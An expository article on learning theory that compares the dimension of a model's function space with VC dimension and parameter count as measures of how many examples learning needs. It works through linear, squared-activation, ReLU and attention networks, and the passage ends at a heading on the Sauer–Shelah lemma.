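# The dimension of a model's function space as a measure of sample complexity, compared with VC dimension and parameter count

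## Parameters, functions and the number of examples learning needs

A parametric model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Learning from data means choosing the parameters so that the formula reproduces known examples and predicts new ones. Each setting of the parameters produces one function. The functions a model can produce form its function space, and the dimension of that space is the number of independent ways the function can change. The dimension can be smaller than the number of parameters, because different settings can produce the same function. Mathematicians who study neural networks use this dimension to estimate how many examples a model needs. Statistical learning theory uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension for the same purpose, and the simplest rule of thumb is to count the parameters.

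### Settings and functions

A model with $p$ real parameters computes a function $f_w$ for each setting $w$ of those parameters. The parameter map sends each $w$ to $f_w$, and the function space is the set of all these functions. Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues (2025), in *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning*, call this set the neuromanifold. Its dimension is $m$.

For the straight line $f(x) = ax + b$, a setting is a pair $(a, b)$, so $p = 2$. Different pairs give different lines, because $b$ is the height of the line at $x = 0$ and $a$ is its slope.

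The model $f(x) = (a + b)x$ also has two parameters, but only their sum affects the output. The settings $(a, b) = (1, 2)$, $(3, 0)$ and $(-7, 10)$ all give the function $3x$, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Although the settings fill a plane, the functions form a one-dimensional family, with one function for each slope.

Neural networks can have the same kind of redundancy as $(a + b)x$, where different parameter settings give the same function. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. In such a network, doubling all the weights leading into a unit and halving all the weights leading out of it leaves the function unchanged. Some architectures don't have this redundancy. In *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable*, Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026) studied networks in which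 each layer adds its input to its own output. They proved that if the activation is a typical polynomial of degree five or more, almost every parameter setting is the only one that gives its function, so $m = p$ for those networks.

### Training error, true error and sample complexity

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates the basic quantities with a person on an island who wants to judge papayas by colour and softness. Each tasted papaya is an example, with an input $x$ (its colour and softness) and an output $y$ (tasty or not). The training error of a rule is the fraction of the $n$ tasted papayas that it gets wrong. The true error is the probability that it gets a fresh papaya from the same distribution wrong. When the output is a number, the average squared difference between prediction and truth usually replaces the fraction of mistakes. The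 true error is the one that matters, but the person can calculate only the training error.

A rule that fits the sample can still be wrong for two reasons. First, the sample may be unrepresentative. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, the chance that the first five are all bad is $0.3^5$, about one in 400. The rule "no papaya is tasty" would then fit the data perfectly and be wrong 70% of the time. Second, even a typical sample is finite and misses fine detail. Learning theory therefore allows a small probability of failure, $\delta$, for the first problem and a small error, $\varepsilon$, for the second. The sample complexity of a class of functions is the smallest $n$ at which some learning procedure has error at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, whatever the distribution of the data.

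"Reaches error $\varepsilon$" can mean two things. In the realisable case, the true function belongs to the class, and the procedure must return a function whose true error is at most $\varepsilon$. In the general case, also called agnostic, the class may contain no correct function, and the procedure must return a function whose true error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest in the class. Fitting a straight line to points on a parabola falls under the general case, and no number of examples will bring the error down to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the error of a fitted function into the error of the best function in the class and the excess over that, and more data shrinks only the excess. Any measure of a class's size relates only to this excess, not to how well the class suits the problem.

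The general case also costs more data. Suppose the class has only $N$ functions. In the realisable case, a function with true error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with all $n$ examples with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. There are at most $N$ such functions, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and this falls to $\delta$ once

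$$n \ge \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a class of a thousand functions, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a hundred examples are enough. The bound for the general case has $\varepsilon^2$ in the denominator and gives 2,120 examples for the same values.

### Uniform convergence

The general bound comes from comparing training error with true error, first for one function and then for the whole class. If a function is chosen before seeing the data, its training error is an average over $n$ independent draws, so it tends to be close to the true error when $n$ is large. If the loss on each example also lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the two errors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

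A learning procedure, however, picks its function after seeing the training data, so a guarantee for one function chosen in advance doesn't cover its choice. It favours functions with low training error, and some of those have low training error by chance. In the extreme case, a rule that memorises the tasted papayas and calls every other papaya bad has zero training error but can have a very high true error.

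The remedy is uniform convergence, which requires training error and true error to be close for every function in the class at once. Suppose the two errors differ by at most 0.05 for every function, and the best function has a true error of 0.10. Its training error is then at most 0.15. The procedure picks the function with the lowest training error, so the chosen function also has a training error of at most 0.15. Its true error is therefore at most 0.20, which is within 0.10 of the best. In general, if the gap is at most $\varepsilon/2$ for every function, the function with the lowest training error has a true error within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class.

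For $N$ functions, the chance that at least one has a gap above $\varepsilon$ is at most $N$ times the bound for one function, or $2N e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Because $N$ multiplies an exponential in $n$, the number of examples needed depends only on the logarithm of $N$. Doubling the class adds the same small amount to $n$ whether the class had ten functions or a billion.

There are infinitely many straight lines, however, and almost any parametric model also contains infinitely many functions. For these classes $\log N$ is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee. A useful bound for an infinite class must replace $\log N$ with a finite quantity.

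### Three candidates

The parameter count $p$ is the first that comes to mind, and there is a quick argument for it. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, say 64, so a model with $p$ parameters has at most $2^{64p}$ settings in practice. Putting that number in place of $N$, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David find that

$$n = \frac{128p + 2\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples suffice in the general case. The requirement grows in proportion to $p$. They treat the result as a rough estimate, and it has an obvious flaw: with 32-bit numbers the leading term would be half as large, although the learning problem is the same. It has a second flaw that matters more here. The argument needs the number of distinct functions, and $2^{64p}$ counts settings. If a computer evaluates $(a + b)x$ by first adding $a$ and $b$ and storing the sum in 64 bits, it can produce at most $2^{64}$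 functions from its $2^{128}$ settings, and the leading term drops from 256 to 128.

The function-space dimension $m$ avoids this second flaw by definition. It is the number of independent directions in which the computed function can change at a typical parameter setting, and it equals the largest rank of the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives.

The definition of VC dimension does not involve parameters. For a class of yes/no functions, it is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way, or "shatter". It does not apply directly to a model whose outputs are numbers, but keeping only the sign of the output turns such a model into a yes/no classifier.

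For the straight line $y = ax + b$, the parameter count, the dimension $m$ of the function space and the VC dimension are all 2. The parameters are $a$ and $b$. The function can change in two independent ways, by tilting and by shifting, so $m = 2$. The signs of $1$, $-1$, $2x - 1$ and $1 - 2x$ give all four labellings of the points 0 and 1, so the VC dimension is at least 2. It is exactly 2 because $ax + b$ changes sign at most once, so it cannot label the outer two of any three points plus and the middle one minus.

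Two is also the number of exact examples needed to identify the true function when it is a straight line. One example, such as $(1, 5)$, leaves infinitely many candidates, namely all lines $y = ax + b$ with $a + b = 5$. A second example, $(3, 9)$, leaves only $y = 2x + 3$, so a third exact example adds no information.

### As many examples as parameters

In school algebra, two equations fix two unknowns. Similarly, each exact example gives one equation, and each parameter is one unknown. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, call it the classical rule of thumb that the number of parameters should roughly equal the number of equations. Pareschi (2026), in *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, applies the same counting to fitting a curve with $p$ coefficients to $n$ points. If $p < n$, usually no curve in the family passes through all the points,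 so one uses the closest fit. If $p = n$, there is normally exactly one perfect fit. If $p > n$, there can be infinitely many, and the data alone do not determine which to use.

Real measurements contain errors, so having only as many examples as parameters is not enough. Suppose the two examples above are each off by half a unit and become $(1, 5.5)$ and $(3, 8.5)$. The only line through them is $y = 1.5x + 4$. At $x = 10$ it predicts 19, but the true value is 23, even though the training error is zero. Averaging out such errors takes several examples per parameter, and how many depends on the desired accuracy.

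Baum and Haussler (1989) derived a rule of this form for neural networks in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* They used the number of weights to bound the VC dimension of networks whose units each output yes or no. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples should be about the number of weights divided by $\varepsilon$, which for 90% accuracy means about ten examples per weight. Bernard Widrow had already suggested this figure as a rule of thumb, and Baum and Haussler reported that it "appears to work fairly well in practice". They compared the weights of a network to the coefficients, or "degrees of freedom", of a regression. The algebra of equations, a worst-case theorem and practical experience with training networks therefore all supported using $p$ to estimate the number of examples needed. As long as $p$, $m$ and the VC dimension are about equal, there is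 no reason to ask which of them determines that number.

The model $(a + b)x$ has two parameters, but a single exact example, such as $(2, 6)$, determines the function. That example shows that the slope is 3. The values of $a$ and $b$ remain unknown, but predictions depend only on their sum. The function-space dimension is 1. The VC dimension of the sign of $(a + b)x$ is also 1, because the label of any one nonzero point determines the labels of all the others. Both dimensions therefore match the number of examples needed here, while the parameter count $p$ overstates it.

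The rule also fits modern networks poorly, since people routinely train them with far more parameters than examples. Bubeck and Sellke compared the rule with earlier experiments in which researchers trained networks to withstand small disturbances of images from MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Equation counting suggests a network with tens of thousands of parameters, but the networks that did well had between 200,000 and 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke explain that a network can fit $n$ noisy examples with about $n$ parameters, but that fitting them with a smooth function takes about $n$ times the input dimension. They call their comparison with the MNIST figures highly speculative. Even if it holds, it concerns how many parameters a good fit requires, not how many examples a network of that size requires. At these sizes a bound proportional to $p$ requires more data than anyone has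 used, so it cannot explain why the networks predict as well as they do.

For mathematicians who study function spaces, $m$ is the natural replacement for the parameter count. Marchetti and colleagues describe it as a measure "more precise than the parameter count", and Dahlgren and colleagues write that it measures the sample complexity of a network. Both examples so far are consistent with that, but $m$ equals the VC dimension in each, so they cannot show which of the two measures sample complexity. The two differ in other models. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2000) compares the parameter count with the VC dimension and with a third dimension obtained from volumes in the space of models. In a model with redundant parameters, the VC dimension and the volume-based dimension are both lower than the parameter count. But the VC dimension can also be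 infinite in a model with finitely many parameters, and even when finite it can exceed the volume-based dimension. When the parameter count, function-space dimension and VC dimension differ, which one measures how much data is needed?

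## Calculating the dimension of a function space, and why it is smaller than the parameter count

Calculating the function-space dimension $m$ takes some calculus, whereas the parameter count $p$ takes only addition. A computer can calculate $m$ for a particular model, and mathematicians have derived formulas for several families of models.

### The rank of the Jacobian

For a model $f_w$ and a finite list $X$ of inputs, the Jacobian is a matrix with one column per parameter. Each column lists the rates at which the outputs on $X$ change as that parameter changes. Sometimes a column is a weighted sum of others, so a small change to its parameter has the same effect on these outputs as changing several other parameters together. The rank of the matrix is the largest number of columns of which none is a weighted sum of the others. It counts the independent ways in which small changes to the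 parameters can change the outputs.

For the line $ax + b$ at the inputs 0 and 1, the column for $a$ is $(0, 1)$, because the slope has no effect at $x = 0$. The column for $b$ is $(1, 1)$. Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. For $(a + b)x$, both columns are $(0, 1)$, so the rank is 1.

The function-space dimension is the largest rank over all parameter settings and all finite lists of inputs:

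$$m = \max_{w,\,X}\ \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial f_w(X)}{\partial w}.$$

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses this definition for neural networks. Since the Jacobian has $p$ columns, $m$ is at most $p$.

Both maxima are needed. With too few inputs, different parameter changes can have the same effect on the output. For example, at the single input $x = 1$, increasing a line's slope and increasing its intercept both raise the output, so the rank is 1. A model with one output needs at least $m$ inputs for its Jacobian to have enough rows to reach rank $m$.

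The rank also depends on the parameter setting. In the model $f(x) = abx$, the columns at $x = 1$ are the single numbers $b$ and $a$. The rank is 1 unless $a = b = 0$, where it is 0 because changing either parameter alone leaves the product at zero. The model can produce every line through the origin, so $m$ should be 1, which is the maximum rank over all settings.

In practice, a program computes the Jacobian at random parameters and random inputs, then finds its rank by counting the singular values above a small threshold. The threshold is needed because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers. If the output is a polynomial in the parameters, one random parameter setting is enough, because the rank falls below its maximum only where certain determinants are zero, and those settings have zero volume. In ReLU networks, the rank can stay below the maximum across whole regions of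 parameter settings, as a later section describes, so a random setting gives only a lower bound on $m$.

### Fibres

The fibre of a function is the set of all parameter settings that produce it. For $(a + b)x$, the fibre of $3x$ is the line $a + b = 3$. For $abx$, it is the curve $ab = 3$. Both fibres are one-dimensional, both models have two parameters, and both have $m = 2 - 1 = 1$. The fibre-dimension theorem makes this subtraction general:

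$$m = p - \dim(\text{typical fibre}).$$

Marchetti and colleagues recommend the theorem as a practical way to calculate $m$, because the fibre is often easier to describe than the function space. The theorem works because of how the parameters can move. At any setting they can move in $p$ independent directions, and the rank of the Jacobian is the number of those that change the function. At a typical setting, the remaining directions run along the fibre, and their number equals the fibre's dimension. In ReLU networks, the fibre's dimension can differ from region to region, and the fibres of lowest dimension give $m$.

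Only a continuous symmetry, in which the parameters can change gradually while the function stays fixed, lowers $m$. Neural networks have both continuous and discrete symmetries. A network passes its input through hidden layers of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually adds a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameter setting but not the function. A layer of 30 neurons has about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$ orderings, so almost every function of such a network has at least that many parameter settings. But no continuous path from one ordering to another preserves the function, so this symmetry does not lower $m$.

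Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, explain this for networks with one hidden layer. The orderings form a discrete group, so they add no direction of movement and don't change the Jacobian's rank. They do affect how many balls it takes to cover the function space, as the section on error bounds discusses. Each neuron can also have a scaling symmetry, which is continuous and removes a dimension. The next three families show how many dimensions continuous symmetries can remove.

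### Linear networks with a narrow middle layer

The simplest family has no activation function at all. A two-layer linear network computes $f(x) = BAx$, where the matrix $A$ turns $N_0$ inputs into $N_1$ hidden numbers and $B$ turns those into $N_2$ outputs. The parameter count is

$$p = N_1(N_0 + N_2).$$

The product $BA$ is all that affects the output. For any invertible $N_1 \times N_1$ matrix $T$, replacing $A$ by $TA$ and $B$ by $BT^{-1}$ gives the same product, since $BT^{-1}TA = BA$. The matrix $T$ has $N_1^2$ entries, and these can vary freely as long as $T$ stays invertible. If the hidden layer is no wider than the input or the output, a typical fibre consists of exactly these alternatives, so

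$$m = N_1(N_0 + N_2 - N_1).$$

Marchetti and colleagues give this formula as their simplest worked example. The function space is the set of matrices of rank at most $N_1$. Once the hidden layer is as wide as the input or the output, the network can compute every linear map from $N_0$ numbers to $N_2$ numbers. The matrix of such a map has $N_0N_2$ entries, so $m$ stays at $N_0N_2$ as the hidden layer gets wider.

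With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the numbers are:

| Hidden width | Parameters $p$ | Dimension $m$ | Redundant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 975 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 7,500 | 25% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 | 95% |

At width 5, the 25 lost dimensions correspond to the 25 entries of $T$, and the parameter count is only slightly larger than the dimension of the function space. The share of redundant parameters grows in proportion to the width until the hidden layer reaches 100 neurons. After that, each extra neuron adds 200 parameters but no new functions.

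A linear network with one output needs only a single hidden neuron to compute every linear function of its inputs. Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*. They gave a "student" network the same weights as a random "teacher" network, so that it matched the teacher perfectly, and calculated the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the student's average squared error with respect to its parameters. At a perfect fit, a small change to the parameters raises the error to second order exactly when it changes the outputs to first order, so the Hessian has the same rank as the Jacobian. For a linear network with $N_0$ inputs, they found that the Hessian has exactly $N_0$ non-zero eigenvalues at every width. A network with 100 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons has 101,000 parameters, but 100 numbers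 are enough to specify the function it computes.

### Squared activations

The second family has a non-linear activation, the square. With $d$ inputs, $k$ hidden neurons, one output and no biases, the network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i\,(v_i \cdot x)^2,$$

where $v_i$ holds the $d$ incoming weights of neuron $i$ and $a_i$ is its outgoing weight. So $p = k(d+1)$. As Dong and Cheng point out, the parameters affect the function only through the symmetric matrix $Q = \sum_i a_i v_i v_i^\top$, because $f(x) = x^\top Q x$. Every symmetric matrix of rank at most $k$ arises in this way, so $m$ is the dimension of the set of such matrices.

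Two continuous symmetries reduce the dimension. The first is rescaling. Multiplying $v_i$ by a number $c$ multiplies the square by $c^2$, and dividing $a_i$ by $c^2$ cancels the change. This freedom allows every $a_i$ to be set to $1$ or $-1$, which leaves $kd$ numbers. The second symmetry mixes neurons. For two neurons and two inputs,

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2,$$

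and the same holds for any other rotation of the pair $(x_1, x_2)$, not just this one by 45 degrees. With $k$ neurons whose outgoing weights are all 1, any rotation of the list of neurons preserves $Q$. Rotations in $k$ dimensions have one angle for each pair of axes, or $k(k-1)/2$ angles in total. If some outgoing weights are $-1$, the transformations are no longer all rotations, but they form a family of the same dimension. Therefore, for $k \le d$,

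$$m = kd - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}.$$

With $d = 100$ inputs and $k = 10$ neurons, $p = 1{,}010$ and $m = 955$. Of the 55 lost dimensions, 10 come from rescaling and 45 from rotations. With 100 neurons, $p = 10{,}100$ and $m = 5{,}050$, which is the number of independent entries in a symmetric $100 \times 100$ matrix. Adding neurons beyond 100 cannot raise $m$, so a network with 1,000 neurons has 101,000 parameters, or 20 per dimension.

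Couto and colleagues proved a formula for a close relative, the activation $z + \epsilon z^2$. For $k < d$ it reads

$$m = d + \frac{d(d+1)}{2} - \frac{\nu^2 + 3\nu}{2}, \qquad \nu = d - k,$$

and the last term disappears when $k \ge d$. For 100 inputs and 10 neurons this gives 965, ten more than for the pure square. The function now has a linear part as well, $\sum_i a_i v_i \cdot x$. Its coefficients are a combination of the ten vectors $v_i$, which adds ten dimensions. The same gain is visible in the symmetries. Multiplying $v_i$ by $c$ multiplies $z$ by $c$ and $z^2$ by $c^2$, so no single change to $a_i$ can cancel both, and the rescaling symmetry disappears. The 45 rotations remain.

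The upper bound on $m$ rises steeply with the degree of the activation. For a polynomial activation of degree $r$, Couto and colleagues bound $m$ by the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree $r$ in $d$ variables, excluding the constant term. With 100 inputs, the bound is 5,150 for degree two and 176,850 for degree three, whatever the network's width.

An activation that is not a polynomial need not put a ceiling on the dimension. Couto and colleagues also tested the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, and the Hessian had full rank in every network they tried, so $m = p$. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves its contribution unchanged, but this symmetry is discrete, like reordering neurons, so it does not lower the dimension. The full-rank result is numerical, not a theorem, and many of the eigenvalues get closer to zero as the network grows,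 which makes the rank of a large network harder to determine.

### ReLU networks: one dimension per hidden neuron

The doubling and halving of weights from the first section works for any positive factor $c$, because the ReLU function $\max(0, z)$ satisfies $\max(0, cz) = c\max(0, z)$. A hidden neuron with incoming weights $u$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$ contributes $v\max(0, u \cdot x + b)$ to the next layer, and

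$$\frac{v}{c}\,\max(0,\; cu \cdot x + cb) = v\,\max(0,\; u \cdot x + b).$$

As $c$ varies, the settings trace out a whole curve for each hidden neuron, and the function stays the same along it. In a network with $h$ hidden neurons, the scales of different neurons can vary independently, so every typical fibre has dimension at least $h$, and

$$m \le p - h.$$

A small example from Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Dimension of Feedfoward ReLU Neural Networks*, makes the count concrete. Their network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output. It computes

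$$\max\bigl(0,\; e\max(0, ax + b) + f\max(0, cx + d) + g\bigr)$$

and has seven parameters. Suppose $d$ is negative and the other six are positive. Then the graph is flat at height $g$, bends upwards at $x = -b/a$ and bends upwards again at $x = -d/c$. Its slope is $ea$ between the bends and $ea + fc$ after them. Five numbers describe this graph, namely two positions, two slopes and a height. This matches $7 - 2 = 5$.

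The rescaling argument gives only an upper bound, because a network might have further continuous symmetries. For one hidden layer, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that on a dense set of settings there are none. Reorderings and positive rescalings account for the whole fibre. The exceptions come either from obvious degeneracies, such as neurons with no effect, or from the identity $\max(0, z) - \max(0, -z) = z$. For example,

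$$\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2) + \max(0, -x_1 - 1) + \max(0, -x_2 - 1) - 6$$

is the same function as

$$\max(0, 2 - x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_1 + 1) + \max(0, x_2 + 1) - 10.$$

The second formula reverses the direction of all three neurons. No reordering or positive rescaling turns one network into the other. But the reversal is a discrete change, so it does not lower the dimension of the function space.

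The dimension $m$ is harder to calculate for deep networks. Earlier proofs that $m = p - h$, the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, covered networks whose layers never widen and networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. In May 2026, Grillo and Montúfar settled nearly all the remaining cases by proving that the formula holds whenever the input and every hidden layer have width at least two.

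The proof recovers the weights from the function itself. A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on across a flat boundary in input space, and the function's slope changes there. A second-layer neuron's input depends on which first-layer neurons are on, so its boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. These bends show which neuron is in the earlier layer. If every boundary in each layer visibly crosses every boundary in the next, the slope changes and bends determine all the weights, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons.

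For every architecture with widths of at least two, Grillo and Montúfar constructed a network with all the necessary crossings and showed that small changes to its weights preserve them. This network lies in a region of parameter settings where fibres have dimension exactly $h$, which is enough to determine $m$ because $m$ is a maximum over settings. The theorem does not establish how much of the parameter space has fibres of this dimension. It also excludes networks with a hidden layer of a single neuron. Everything after that layer depends on one number, so the boundaries of later neurons cannot cross and the argument does not apply.

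A network can have further redundancy even when it needs all its neurons. Call a network minimal if no network with narrower hidden layers can compute its function. Grillo and Montúfar built a region of minimal networks whose fibres have at least two dimensions beyond the rescalings. In the last hidden layer of these networks, two neurons are switched on for every input. A ReLU neuron that is always on passes its sum through unchanged, so the pair acts as a two-layer linear network of width two. As in the linear family, a $2 \times 2$ matrix $T$ can mix the two neurons. Two of its four entries are ordinary rescalings, and the other two give the extra dimensions.

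Both neurons are nevertheless necessary. The functions in this region form a set whose dimension is two less than that of the whole function space. Removing any hidden neuron lowers the dimension by at least three, so the narrower networks cannot represent every function in the set. The formula for $m$ still holds because the networks in this region occupy only part of the parameter space, but the Jacobian has lower rank there.

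### Deep polynomial networks and attention layers

For deep networks whose neurons raise their weighted sum to a fixed power, the formula resembles the one for ReLU. These networks' weights can also be rescaled without changing the function, so without biases $m$ is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. According to *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025), $m$ equals this bound exactly when a typical function has only finitely many parameter settings, not counting rescalings and reorderings. The paper proves that a deep network has this property if each pair of successive layers, treated as a small network with a suitably reduced number of inputs, has it. Networks whose layers never widen therefore reach the bound, under mild conditions on the powers.

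Those conditions explain the squared activations above. For a network with one hidden layer that is no wider than the input, the test in Usevich and colleagues requires at least a cubic activation if there is one output, but a square is enough for two outputs. The second output rules out the rotations, because a rotation of the neurons that preserves one weighted sum of squares normally changes a second sum of the same squares with different weights. With 100 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and squared activations, $m$ is 955 for one output. For two outputs there are 1,020 weights and $m = 1{,}010$, so only the ten rescalings remain. The residual networks of Dahlgren and colleagues reach $m = p$ because their activation mixes several powers, which rules out rescaling as well.

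The attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, also contain a linear bottleneck. These layers let each position in a text draw on other positions according to a score. For positions with vectors $x$ and $y$, an attention head calculates the score $(Qx) \cdot (Ky)$, where the matrices $Q$ and $K$ map the vectors to fewer coordinates. The score depends on $Q$ and $K$ only through the product $Q^\top K$, so, as in the two-layer linear network, replacing $Q$ with $AQ$ and $K$ with $A^{-\top}K$ leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix $A$.

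Suppose the vectors have 512 entries and the head shortens them to 64. Then $Q$ and $K$ together have 65,536 entries, and at least $64^2 = 4{,}096$ dimensions are redundant. A typical head uses another pair of matrices of the same size to produce its output, with the same redundancy. In total, at least 8,192 of the head's 131,072 dimensions are redundant, or one sixteenth.

This is a lower bound on the redundancy, and exact results exist only for simplified layers. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, cited by Marchetti and colleagues, study "lightning" attention, which leaves out the softmax, the step that turns scores into positive weights that sum to one. The layer is then a polynomial of degree three in its input, so algebraic methods apply. It also has one more symmetry, since doubling all the scores and halving the output matrix leaves the result unchanged. The softmax removes that symmetry,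 because doubling the scores does not double the weights. Grillo and Montúfar say that the classification of symmetries for full transformers has only started.

### How large the gap is

For ordinary ReLU networks the correction is tiny. Consider a network for the MNIST digits, whose images have 784 pixels, with three hidden layers of 30 neurons and ten outputs. Its parameter count is

$$785 \cdot 30 + 31 \cdot 30 + 31 \cdot 30 + 31 \cdot 10 = 25{,}720.$$

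There are 90 hidden neurons, so $m = 25{,}630$, which is 0.35% less than $p$. Any estimate of the number of examples that is proportional to the count falls by the same percentage when $m$ replaces $p$.

Making the network wider shrinks the correction further relative to the parameter count. With two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, $p = 1{,}796{,}010$ and $m = 1{,}794{,}010$, a difference of about 0.1%, because each hidden neuron adds hundreds of weights but removes only one dimension. Both counts are about thirty times the 60,000 examples in MNIST. If a network of this size predicts well on new digits, the rescaling symmetry cannot be the reason. Reorderings do not change the dimension, so a lower dimension from reorderings cannot be the reason either.

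The parameter count can far exceed the dimension when the function space has a maximum dimension that doesn't depend on the network's width. This maximum is 10,000 for the linear network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and 5,050 for the network with squared activations and 100 inputs. Once a network is wide enough to reach the maximum, widening it further adds only redundant parameters. A narrow linear layer inside a larger model has a smaller share of redundant parameters, equal to its width divided by the total number of its inputs and outputs. ReLU networks with widths of at least two have no maximum dimension. By Grillo and Montúfar's formula, each neuron added to a hidden layer adds as many dimensions as there are neurons in the layers directly before and after it.

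How much smaller $m$ is than $p$ depends on the architecture. It can be smaller by a factor of twenty or more for a model built from products of matrices or low-degree polynomials, but it is nearly equal to $p$ for the plain ReLU networks whose success with few examples is the puzzle.

### Growing a transformer

The Jacobian can also show how many independent directions a trained model gains from additional parameters. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (Lok, 2026) measured this on a transformer with 253 million parameters in 12 blocks. Each transformer block adds its output to its input. Lok appended 36 blocks, raising the total to 857 million parameters, and multiplied the output of each new block by a gate, a single number $\alpha$, so that the input $x$ becomes $x + \alpha B(x)$. All gates started at zero, so the larger model initially computed exactly the same function as the original.

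At that moment the 604 million new parameters added at most 36 new directions. The derivative of the output with respect to any weight inside a new block contains the factor $\alpha$, which is zero, so this derivative is also zero. The derivative with respect to the gate depends instead on what the block would add if the gate opened, which is usually not zero. Each new block thus contributes only one active direction, its gate. Lok found that the 36 gate directions were independent. As a check on the method, Lok disabled a quarter, a half and three quarters of the new blocks, and the count fell to 27, 18 and 9.

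The upper limit of 36 follows from the calculus alone. The experiment tests whether the gates add directions that the old parameters did not already supply, and its evidence is incomplete. On one batch of test text the model has 12.9 million output numbers, so the full Jacobian would have about $10^{16}$ entries, too many to store. Lok instead compared the gate directions with 64 random directions from the old parameters and found that all 36 remained independent. Lok reports that the result also held for much larger samples. But the old model has 253 million parameters, far more than the batch has outputs, and a sample cannot rule out that their directions together cover everything the gates can do on that batch.

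The number 36 also applies only at the moment of insertion, when every gate is zero, because a derivative measures the effect of an infinitely small change at one setting. The model $f(x) = ax + \alpha(x + b)^2$ shows the same effect. Its derivatives with respect to $a$, $\alpha$ and $b$ are $x$, $(x + b)^2$ and $2\alpha(x + b)$. At $\alpha = 0$ the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, and the rank is 2. When $\alpha$ and $b$ are both non-zero, the rank is 3. The function-space dimension is the maximum rank over all settings, so it is 3. Similarly, the weights inside the new blocks start to affect the output once training opens the gates. The larger transformer's function-space dimension is therefore more than 36 above the old one, and could be hundreds of millions above it.

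After the insertion, Lok continued training on other text and on computer code. The 36 gate directions remained independent throughout, but the model forgot much of what it had learned. On one of the earlier collections, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error for text, rose from 28 to 481. The rank can stay constant during severe forgetting because the number of directions in which a function can change does not determine which function the model computes.

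The measurements after training also covered only the gates. A second way of adding blocks shows how many new directions such a partial count can miss. It uses no gate and sets the last weights of each new block to zero, which also preserves the old function. For this method, Lok reports no new directions at insertion and 36 after training. But this count includes only the effect of scaling each block's whole output, which does nothing when the output is zero. Changing the last weights does alter the function, even at insertion, so the true number of new directions at insertion is not zero. For both methods, the total number of independent directions in the trained model with 857 million parameters has not been measured.

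## VC dimension and how it differs from the number of parameters

The VC dimension can be far larger than $p$ or $m$ because it depends only on how a class of functions can label finite sets of points, not on the directions in which a model can change.

### Shattering and the growth function

A class of yes/no functions can label a set of $n$ points in at most $2^n$ ways, and different functions often produce the same labelling. The growth function $\Pi(n)$ is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on a set of $n$ points. The class shatters a set if it produces every possible labelling of it. The VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, which is the largest $n$ for which $\Pi(n) = 2^n$. If there is no largest $n$, $V$ is infinite.

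The simplest example is a threshold on the number line, which labels every point to the right of some number $a$ plus and every other point minus. On $n$ points, the plus labels always form a block at the right-hand end, so there are $n + 1$ possible labellings. A threshold can give a single point either label, but thresholds produce only three of the four labellings of two points, because none labels the left point plus and the right point minus, so $V = 1$.

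A half-plane classifier draws a line in the plane and labels one side plus and the other minus. Such classifiers shatter the corners of a triangle, meaning they can produce all eight labellings. If all three corners have the same label, a line that misses the triangle works. In the other six labellings, one corner differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them.

For any four points, some labeling cannot be produced by a half-plane. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on its edge, label it minus and the others plus. A half-plane that contains the three corners contains the whole triangle, including the point labeled minus. Otherwise the four points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral. Label the ends of one diagonal plus and the ends of the other minus. The plus side of the line would contain the whole first diagonal and the minus side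 the whole second one, but the diagonals cross, and the crossing point cannot be on both sides. So $V = 3$ for half-planes.

To have VC dimension at least $V$, a class needs to shatter only one set of size $V$. Half-planes cannot shatter three points on a line, since they cannot separate the middle point from the outer two, but this does not lower their VC dimension.

### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

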